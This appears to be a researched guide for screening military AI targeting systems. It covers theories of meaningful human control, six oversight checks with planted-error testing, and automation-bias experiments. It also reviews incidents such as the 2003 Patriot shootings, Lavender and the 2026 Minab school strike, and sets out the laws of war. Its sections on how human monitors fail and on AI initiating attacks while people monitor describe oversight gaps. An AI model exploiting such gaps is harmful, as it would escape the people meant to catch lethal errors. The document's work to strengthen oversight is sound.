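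This is a helpful way to describe a system, but it is a lenient test. He counts the C-RAM base-defence gun as under human control even in its fully autonomous mode, because the engineers who wrote its software built their judgement into it. Nearly any well-tested weapon could pass on that basis. He acknowledges that the Red Cross doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control while the weapon selects targets. A screener who accepts "human control" as an answer should therefore ask who exercises it and at what stage.

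### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to say what "meaningful" adds to "human control". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. For example, a person with a severe phobia of open spaces may see a good reason to help someone in the street and still be unable to go out. Under this theory, the person is not responsible for staying inside, because the mind that causes the behaviour does not respond to reasons in the way that responsibility requires. The paper extends this idea to machines and proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

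The first is tracking, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. Being right isn't enough, because the system may be right by accident. In one example, an image classifier appeared to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking therefore depends on what the system would do if the facts were different. It should report children at the target if there are any, and report none if there are none.

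An assessor can test this by altering a video in which the drone attacks a tank. The drone should break off the attack after a relevant change, such as adding a crew member with raised hands, but behave the same after an irrelevant one, such as adding snow to the road. If the snow changes its behaviour and the surrender does not, the system fails the tracking condition, even if its accuracy score is excellent.

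Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers, lawmakers or policymakers instead of the operator's. A weapon that did not carry out a panicking operator's order to fire at a hospital might satisfy the tracking condition better than one that did. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad cause.

The second condition, tracing, is that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who designed or used it and who properly understands both the system and their own responsibility for its effects. That person need not have been in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is responsible for deciding to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system should find out beforehand whether it will allow the right action in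 an emergency. If the manufacturer made that impossible to find out, responsibility may move to the manufacturer.

To test tracing, an assessor can pick an attack from an exercise, ask who would be accountable for it, and interview that person. A colonel named on the authorisation does not meet the condition if they cannot say when the software confuses tractors with tanks.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon, so the theory is more permissive than Article 36's definition. The theory also leaves someone else to choose the "reasonable threshold" for how reliably a system must respond to the facts.

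### Limits on the weapon, the place and the supervision

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) give more practical advice in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They propose three kinds of control to compensate for the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. The ICRC's page on the report lists them as controls on the weapon's parameters (such as the types of target), controls on the environment of use, and human supervision.

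For the road-search drone, a control on the weapon could limit its targets to tanks and end the search after 20 minutes. A control on the environment could confine the drone to a road that civilians have left. An operator could supervise it through a video feed and an abort button. If jamming makes supervision unreliable, the commander can tighten the other two controls, for example by cutting the search to five minutes over a single kilometre.

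Such a trade has limits, because no amount of supervision makes it sensible to send the drone over a crowded market, where the operator would have to reject hundreds of wrong matches in a row. Restricting the environment also works only if the information about it is accurate and current, since a road that was empty at dawn may be full of refugees by nine o'clock.

### Six checks and the evidence for them

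The theories and controls above can be reduced to six checks on the people who oversee a system.

| Check | What to ask | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can the person see the source material as well as the software's conclusion? | A recording of the screen during a realistic exercise |
| Time | How long does each decision get, and how long does a proper one take? | Seconds per decision from the system's logs, including the busiest hour |
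| Competence | Can the person predict when the system will fail? | Scores from tests with planted errors, by operator and type of error |
| Authority to refuse | Can the most junior reviewer say no without permission or penalty? | Standing orders, the rejection rate, and what happened after past refusals |
| Workload | How many decisions, screens and other duties does one person have? | Duty rosters and peak numbers per person |
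| Accountability | Who answers for a wrong attack, and could that person have prevented it? | Named posts, and logs from which an investigator can reconstruct a decision |

Boardman and McNeish, who work at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, have a similar list, drawn from research for NATO. They ask whether a person has freedom of choice, can affect the system's behaviour, has time, understands the situation, understands the system, and can predict what it will do. They also give examples of how to write these conditions into a contract. One requires the system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project has to replace the bracketed words with something measurable, which is the hardest part of the work. A buyer should do this before seeing the supplier's test results, because otherwise "sufficient" may come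 to mean whatever the product achieved.

When an operator's information is flawed, the operator usually can't see the flaw. If the screen shows only a label and a score, such as "weapons store, 91", the operator can agree or disagree with the score but has nothing to check it against. Human Rights Watch warns that such an operator applies the law to a picture of the situation they can't test. An operator who can open the drone video behind the label and see its date might notice that the video is three weeks old.

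Reviewers may have formal authority to reject a target but little practical ability to do so. If approving a target takes one click but rejecting it requires a written explanation and a call to a superior, a tired reviewer will approve doubtful cases because it is easier. A daily quota of targets has the same effect. An assessor can find both problems by asking a junior reviewer to reject a target during an exercise and timing how long it takes.

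Accountability is a check on the organisation as well as the operator. In August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy's investigation blamed the crew, but civilian investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy charged the captain and a chief petty officer. According to a press report that DiNapoli cites, nobody who developed or introduced the system was known to have faced consequences. If only the crew were held accountable for similar errors with a targeting program, the next crew would have to use the same interface. The accountability record should therefore include the supplier's design decisions and the names of the people who made them.

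### Two hundred recommendations in a shift

Time and workload are the easiest checks to quantify. Suppose an officer spends a ten-hour shift reviewing targets that a program recommends. With 200 recommendations and no breaks, the officer has an average of three minutes for each. If the program gains new data sources and produces 1,000, the average falls to 36 seconds. If meals and briefings take up two hours of the shift, the averages are 2 minutes 24 seconds and about 29 seconds.

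Averages also hide the difficult cases. If ten of the 200 targets need 20 minutes each, the other 190 get just over two minutes.

Suppose 20 of the 200 recommendations are wrong. An officer who catches 60 percent of the errors stops 12 and approves the other 8. If haste lowers the rate to 30 percent, the officer stops 6 and approves 14, so 6 more wrong targets receive human approval even though the software is no worse.

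| Recommendations per shift | Time for each | Wrong | Caught | Wrong but approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 minutes | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| 200 | 3 minutes | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| 1,000 | 36 seconds | 100 | 30% | 70 |

The last row assumes that one in ten recommendations is still wrong and that the shorter time lowers the officer's detection rate to 30 percent. The officer receives five times as many recommendations as in the first row but wrongly approves nearly nine times as many, because there are more errors and the officer catches a smaller share of them. These detection rates are invented, and experiments would be needed to measure how many errors real reviewers miss under pressure.

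An organisation could keep the three minutes by assigning five officers to the 1,000 recommendations or by capping the number the program issues. It could also add a second reviewer for each target. If two officers each miss 40 percent of errors independently, together they would miss only 16 percent, or about 3 of the original 20. But if the same blurred image misleads them both, or the second officer can see that the first has approved, the second review may catch few additional errors.

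A military staff sometimes cannot spend three minutes on each target, for example when rockets are already in the air. But a staff that chose to generate 1,000 recommendations a day created much of its own time pressure, and Human Rights Watch argues that such pressure cannot excuse skipping precautions.

### Why rejection rates need planted errors

Suppliers and armed forces may offer the rejection rate as proof that people are checking the program's recommendations. A rate of zero over thousands of recommendations is a bad sign, since no known targeting program is that accurate. Other rates are hard to interpret because they don't show how many errors the reviewer missed. Suppose an officer reviews 200 recommendations and rejects 6, all of them wrong. The rejection rate is 3 percent whether the program made only those 6 errors or made 20 and the officer let 14 wrong targets through.

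A high refusal rate can also mislead. An officer who catches 12 errors but also refuses 18 correct recommendations has a refusal rate of 15 percent. That may be acceptable caution, or the officer may be guessing.

Assessors can separate these cases by planting recommendations they know to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. For a targeting program, the test should be run in an exercise, or with a safeguard that stops an approved fake from reaching a weapon. The planted errors should resemble the program's real mistakes, such as targeting a school that used to be a barracks. Catching an obvious fake, such as a target in the middle of the ocean, only shows that the reviewer is paying some attention.

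Planting more errors gives a more precise measure of how often a reviewer catches them. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the measured rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 53 to 67 percent. Assessors should spread these errors over many ordinary shifts, because reviewers who see one every few minutes will become more suspicious than usual. They should also score how reviewers handle correct recommendations, so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything.

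The time reviewers spend on each decision helps explain a poor score. If reading a target file aloud takes 50 seconds and most approvals in the logs came within 15, the reviewers were not reading the files. Slow decisions are weaker evidence that they were, because a reviewer may leave a file open while answering the phone.

### Checking approvals, or checking the launch

In a semi-autonomous system, each human approval is a safeguard that can fail on its own, so the assessor should sample individual approvals from quiet and busy shifts and compare what the operator could see with what they decided. If a drone waits for an operator to approve each vehicle as a target, the assessor can plant tractors among the vehicles to test whether the operator looks at the picture or just presses the button.

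A fully autonomous system offers no such approvals to sample. Before launch, a commander can check which kinds of vehicle use the road, how often the software confuses them, and how long that information will stay true. Nobody can tell yet whether a particular vehicle is a tractor, because the drone hasn't found it.

Suppose the commander looks at aerial photographs taken at 9:00 and launches the drone at 9:40. If it can search for 90 minutes, its last attack may come at 11:10, when the photographs are 130 minutes old. If a school bus uses the road at 10:30, the search has to end before then. For this situation, Boardman and McNeish require that the people in charge have the information to understand the likely future conditions in which the system will act outside their supervision.

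The six checks still apply, but to the decision to launch. Assessors can ask for a record of each activation, showing who authorised it, what they knew, how old the information was and which limits they set. Assessors can also calculate how often commanders refused a proposed mission or narrowed its area (their rejection rate). And they can plant errors in mission plans, for instance by drawing a search area that includes a hospital shown on the latest map but missing from the one in the planning software.

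Supervision after launch needs separate checks. Boardman and McNeish write that live supervision may not be feasible when the link is down, the system has to react too fast, there are too many systems to watch, or the information is too complex to follow. In those conditions, only the controls set beforehand remain. A supervisor can have too much to watch even with a fast link. If each drone raises an alert every five minutes and each alert takes 40 seconds to assess properly, five drones occupy one person for 200 of every 300 seconds. Eight drones would need 320 seconds, more than the 300 available. Even with five, some alerts will arrive together, so an assessor should test whether the drones wait for the supervisor or attack while the alert is still in the queue.

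## How well do people oversee targeting systems in practice?

No armed force appears to have published how many errors its reviewers catch when they check a targeting program's recommendations. The best substitutes are experiments, mostly with civilians and cadets, and a handful of incidents. In some experiments, people followed wrong advice less than a tenth of the time, while in others they deferred to random advice more than half the time.

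### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, a "team member" then offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

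Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and how often they did so depended partly on their background in AI. The predicted chance of changing an answer was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Some of the advice was right, so a changed answer was not always a mistake. The study therefore measures willingness to follow advice better than it measures automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

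For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets' mistakes with those of 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the paper's statistical model gives about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

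The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is probably too high. It is described as covering only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or about 520 times in total, and the table includes 516 trials. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer would then be counted as rejecting correct advice.

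The cadets' better result may not come from military training. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. People who can do a task themselves need less advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause. The civilians also took part in 2022, three years before the cadets.

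Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5 percent of trials, against 4.6 percent). The description made almost no difference to the civilians. A buyer would want operators to respond as the cadets did if the description is true. If a supplier exaggerates its testing, operators who pay attention to test records will trust the product too much.

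### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference. Participants saw eight grey images in succession, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot admitted that it could be wrong, and it actually agreed or disagreed with participants at random.

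| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72% | 65% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

In the second experiment, when the robot contradicted participants, they reversed their decisions about firing about two-thirds of the time and ended up less accurate than chance. A humanoid robot had little more influence than a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

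Participants had no independent way to check their answers once the symbol had disappeared. They had only their memory of it, which they did not trust, and they rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100. It is fairly reasonable to defer to a partner who seems competent in that position. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures and call for studies with trained personnel. Their result is most relevant to a reviewer whose screen shows a label and a score but no source material.

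A robot's recommendations may influence people's value judgements as well as their identifications, and a human adviser's may influence them just as much. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, in almost equal proportions whether the adviser was a robot or a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma has no agreed right answer, and no group went without advice, so the study can't show how many cadets made a mistake or would have changed their minds anyway.

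### How far the experiments carry over

In a later study by Horowitz and Kahn, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians had. Civilian figures may therefore overstate how often trained staff would follow wrong advice. The result also undermines Horowitz and Kahn's original argument that there was no reason to expect the public to identify aircraft differently from people who do it for a living.

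But expertise only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. Unlike Holbrook's participants, the radiologists could see the evidence and were trained to read it.

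Experiments may also underestimate the problem, because they contain far more errors than a working product should. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row may look less carefully at the next one. The cadets' experiment also typically took 12 minutes, which is too short to reproduce the fatigue of a long shift. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that fatigue made participants more confident in their false alarms. Software that pointed out possible targets did not improve their performance when they were alert, but their detection with it held up when they were tired.

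None of these experiments tested a targeting program in actual use. The advice in the aircraft, drone and mammogram studies was scripted or random, and consisted of a short verdict. Current language models can add a fluent justification, which may well make bad advice more convincing, but the clinical review found no study that had tested this directly. The percentages therefore don't predict what an air force's reviewers will miss. But they are good evidence that an organisation can't assume its reviewers will catch errors just because they are intelligent, well-meaning and allowed to refuse.

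### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Incidents show how people oversee these systems under real pressure, though there is usually no comparison group. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Patriot tracks and classifies incoming objects by computer, and can fire automatically or only when its crew orders it to.

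The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The British military inquiry described roughly this sequence:

1. The Tornado descended towards the battery at high speed. The software's broad criteria matched this flight path to an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.
2. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no valid reply. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery lacked the codes for one type of query.
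3. The crew saw a symbol for a missile heading straight at them and had about a minute to decide. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they could reach headquarters only through another battery.
4. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

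The crew had the authority to refuse but very little basis for challenging the label. Their training had also focused on recognising threats in general and taught them little about spotting false alarms.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot hit on 2 April. According to published accounts, the system falsely detected a ballistic missile, and a commander ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without meaning to fire yet. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. People seem to have lost track of which mode the battery was in, whereas in the first case a person approved a wrong identification.

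Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to the automatic settings. The accidents show that a crew's errors can result from its equipment, training and orders, so replacing the crew might not have prevented either shooting. Two accidents can't show how often crews correctly overruled a Patriot, and the system's 2003 software was much simpler than today's image recognition.

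### Did reviewers spend 20 seconds on Lavender's targets?

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published a report on Lavender, a program that scores people in Gaza on their likely membership of armed groups. The report drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. One said he would spend about 20 seconds on each target at one stage of the war, which is the most widely repeated figure about oversight of military AI. According to the report, reviewers used the time mainly to check that the target was a man.

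The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the conditions of international law and its own directives. Kahn and colleagues also doubt it. In a footnote, they call the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect", citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept.

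That explanation doesn't settle how long the reviews took, because commanders could have accepted a low level of confidence and reviewers could also have spent 20 seconds on each name. The figure is a former insider's estimate, which is evidence but can't show how common such short reviews were, or whether other people examined the same target before or afterwards. The military's statement describes what analysts are supposed to do. Logs of when reviewers opened each file, what they looked at and when they approved it would answer the question, but they are not public. A screener should cite the 20 seconds as a disputed allegation and ask for the equivalent logs from any system under examination.

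### The Iran war and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but has not published it, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials. Several outlets took these officials' accounts from the same Bloomberg investigation, so their articles do not independently confirm them.

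The error began with an outdated record. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017 and a football pitch in 2018. US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military seven years later.

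In February, the White House demanded an overwhelming attack, which officials say left less time to finalise targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That average isn't a measure of how long anyone spent on the school, since many people worked in parallel and could have prepared targets well in advance.

Maven, the US military's targeting platform, was part of this process. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, some staff at US Central Command had relied on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, these staff were relying on the software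 for checks that its supplier expected them to do themselves.

Central Command's unit for preventing civilian harm might have noticed the school, but it had lost most of its staff. The Ukrainian outlet Focus, in *Провал розвідки і технологій*, reports from the same investigation that the unit had shrunk from ten people to one and that nobody from it reviewed the site.

| Claim | Basis | Standing |
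|---|---|---|
| US forces used AI to help plan the attacks | Statements by Central Command's own commander | Established |
| The targeting database wrongly listed the site as military | Officials' accounts, consistent with satellite images | Well supported |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven to catch old data | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry | Reported, not published |
| Maven recommended the school as a target | Bloomberg's reporting | Reported, not officially confirmed |
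| AI chose the school without a human decision | No public evidence | Unsupported |
| A slower review would have saved the school | Inference from the visible playground and walls | Plausible, untested |

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the same distinction, noting that nothing reported so far shows that the software picked the school by itself. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in late October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This is his opinion, and even if he is right, the person who made the decision could still have relied heavily on the software.

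Some former officials go further and blame humans, not AI, because people had fed Maven stale data. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports this view and an estimate that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60 percent of the time. The estimate probably matters little for Minab, where the main problem seems to have been a wrong database entry, not a misread image. The former officials are right about where the error started, but a reviewer's job includes catching errors that start elsewhere, and reviewers can have fewer chances to do so when software delivers more targets in less time. A buyer should therefore have the contract specify who checks the age of the data behind each recommendation. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence and look for reasons to disqualify a target.

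### The case for more automation

People made similar mistakes long before AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The US government said that planners had picked the wrong building and that the databases meant to catch such errors still showed the embassy at its old address. China did not accept this explanation. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The passengers might have survived if the crew had trusted the system more.

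Some experimental evidence also supports giving reviewers AI assistance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who reviewed court cases with and without an AI assistant. Unassisted people did worse than the assistant on every requirement. Assisted people followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. Court paperwork is a favourable setting, because reviewers can check the recommendation against the documents and are not under fire. Even so, the study is useful because it measures the benefit of correct advice, while some experiments count only the harm from wrong advice.

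Software could easily repeat a dull targeting check that people skip. NDTV reports that several experts want software to compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. The Minab school had its own website, so such a comparison might have found it.

A fair test would use old target files on sites that investigators have since confirmed as military or civilian, including some civilian sites that outdated records list as military. Researchers would randomly assign the files to serving targeting staff working alone, to the software alone, and to staff using the software. They would count the civilian sites each group approved and the military sites it rejected. Each group would work once with ample time and once at wartime speed, because the software's advantage may depend on the pace.

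The test also has to measure the total number of errors, not just the error rate. Suppose staff without the software approve 100 targets a day and 5 percent are wrong, while staff using it approve 1,000 and 2 percent are wrong. The error rate falls by more than half, but the number of wrong targets rises from 5 to 20 a day. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the extra 900 attacks replace more harmful ways of fighting or add to them. Researchers can't determine that from an experiment, so they would also need records from actual campaigns.

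### When AI initiates and people monitor

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a possible future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. The description appears in a new chapter on the future of targeting and does not itself authorise any weapon. The doctrine is unpublished, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions".

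The document also warns the military against over-relying on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war. The document calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. It adds material on reducing civilian harm, though it is unclear whether any of this reflects lessons from Iran.

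The experiments give reasons to worry about this arrangement. In nearly all of them, somebody asked the participant for a decision. A monitor has to notice without a prompt that a decision is needed, and Kahn and colleagues point out that their design couldn't measure failures to notice. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a survey of public attitudes, summarises older research suggesting that people who monitor automation become less aware of the situation and find it harder to intervene. The F/A-18 shooting fits that pattern.

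Monitoring also rules out one of the better-supported ways to reduce reliance on bad advice, which is to have people commit to their own answer first. A monitor can't do that when the AI has already acted. This drawback may be worth accepting if a missile is seconds from a ship, because waiting for a person could be deadlier. The evidence gives no good reason to accept it for planned attacks on buildings, where staff often have hours or days.

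This evidence doesn't show that AI-initiated attacks would go wrong more often overall, since the software might make fewer errors than the people it replaces. But the safety case would then depend mostly on the quality of the software. A supplier that proposes such a system should have to show the software's error rate without human correction, and the human monitor should count toward the safety case only to the extent that tests show monitors stopping wrong attacks in time.

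### Which checks have evidence behind them

The evidence supports some oversight checks better than others. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a review of research on people working with AI, reports that requiring people to make an initial decision before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. It also finds that numerical confidence scores and common kinds of explanation do not reliably help people judge when to trust a system, and can make over-reliance worse. These findings weaken the case for suppliers offering a score beside each target as their main aid to oversight.

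| Check | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the advice | Reduced over-reliance in civilian experiments, but Holbrook's participants decided first and still usually gave way | Moderate, as a partial remedy |
| Competence | Cadets and experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than others | Moderate, though the cause is unclear and many errors remained |
| Access to source material | Holbrook's participants had nothing to check and usually gave way, but radiologists with the image in front of them also got most ratings wrong after a bad suggestion; Minab's reviewers apparently worked from an old record | Mixed, and not sufficient alone |
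| Time and workload | People changed answers slightly more often in harder, faster rounds; the Patriot crew had about a minute | Indirect, with no known safe minimum |
| Authority to refuse | None of the experiments made refusal costly | Plausible only |
| Accountability | None of the experiments varied who would answer for an error | Plausible only |
| Second reviewer | Not tested here, and two reviewers may share one faulty database | Plausible only |

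A check can be worth requiring even if its benefit is plausible but untested. For example, an officer who needs a colonel's permission to reject a target will probably reject fewer targets, so removing that requirement is reasonable without experimental evidence. But a supplier should not present such a measure as proof that its operators will catch errors.

Planting errors is the most direct way to get that proof, and most of the experiments did some version of this. The experimenters made errors common so that they could measure them in a short session. A buyer has months and can plant one wrong recommendation among several hundred good ones, which is closer to the conditions in which a reviewer would have come across the school in Minab.

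## What do law and government policy already require?

An organisation can set its own standards for autonomy, shutdown and oversight, but it also has to know which requirements others impose on it. Treaties and statutes bind the states, companies and people they cover. A funding condition binds only those who take the money. Government policy binds the government's own staff and reaches suppliers mainly through contracts. Proposals are not binding. A supplier's promise of "compliance with international norms on autonomous weapons" could refer to any of these, so the screener should ask which one.

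| Instrument | Kind | Whom it binds | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions | Binding international law | States, armed groups and the people who fight for them | In force |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (weapons reviews) | Binding treaty | States that have joined the protocol, which the United States has not | In force |
| EU AI Act | Binding EU law | Providers and users of AI, except for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | In force, with duties starting in stages |
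| European Defence Fund regulation | Funding condition | Projects that seek the Fund's money | In force; the budget runs to the end of 2027 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Government policy | The Department of Defense | 2023 text; no update apparently published by early December 2026 |
| US Senate committee's rules | Proposal | Nobody yet | Approved in committee in June 2026; final defence act still open in October |
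| UN expert group's text | Agreed but non-binding | Nobody | Basis for further talks in 2027 and 2028 |

### The rules of war

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons, as A News points out. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, which was added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. The core of these rules also binds states outside the protocol, including the United States, as customary law. None of the rules mentions autonomy. They place duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, who can fulfil those duties only if they know how the weapon behaves.

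**Distinction** means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would give a definite military advantage at the time. A tank usually qualifies by its nature, but a bus may qualify only while it is carrying soldiers. The rule also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A commander using a drone to search a road for tanks therefore needs to know how often the software labels other vehicles as tanks and whether it can recognise a surrender, neither of which can be worked out from an overall accuracy of 96 percent.

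**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The law provides no formula for weighing the two, so somebody has to judge each case. Suppose eight of the ten kilometres of road run through empty fields and the other two pass a market. Destroying a tank in the fields may be clearly lawful, but destroying the same tank beside the market could kill thirty shoppers. The drone's software might give the tank the same confidence score in both places. Because the software determines where the attack happens after launch, the commander should either exclude the two kilometres at the market or be able to justify an attack there.

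Planners and commanders must take **precautions in attack** to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The duty to cancel does not generally ban weapons that nobody can recall. Artillery crews cannot recall a shell, and a commander who cannot learn of a change cannot react to it. But the choice of weapon is also a precaution. If a unit could have used the drone's approval mode but chose a search without a radio link for no good military reason, a lawyer could argue that the unit broke the rule before the drone took off.

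| Rule | What the commander has to judge | Screening answers that help |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether the target will be a military one when the weapon strikes | Target types in each mode, errors by type of object, age of the target data |
| Proportionality | Whether the civilian harm would be excessive at any place the weapon may strike | Who fixes the target and when, size and length of the search, effects of the warhead |
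| Precautions | Whether a feasible step would reduce the harm | Time needed to abort, fallback state, what reviewers can see and how long they have |

An attack that kills civilians is not automatically unlawful. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time and on what they could feasibly have checked. Investigators of the strike on the school in Minab would have to establish whether staff could have compared the old database entry with newer satellite images beforehand. A screening file can help such an inquiry by showing whether the buyer knew the software relied on undated records.

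### The legal weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) stresses that this review is a legal obligation for many states. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but has required reviews under its own policy since the 1970s.

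Reviewers typically first check whether the weapon falls under a specific ban, such as those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers. They then consider whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. Finally, they may attach conditions. For example, they could find the road-search drone lawful against armour on roads that civilians have left, but unlawful for searches in towns. Anyone screening a supplier that advertises "a positive Article 36 review" should therefore ask which state carried it out, for which version and mode, and on what conditions.

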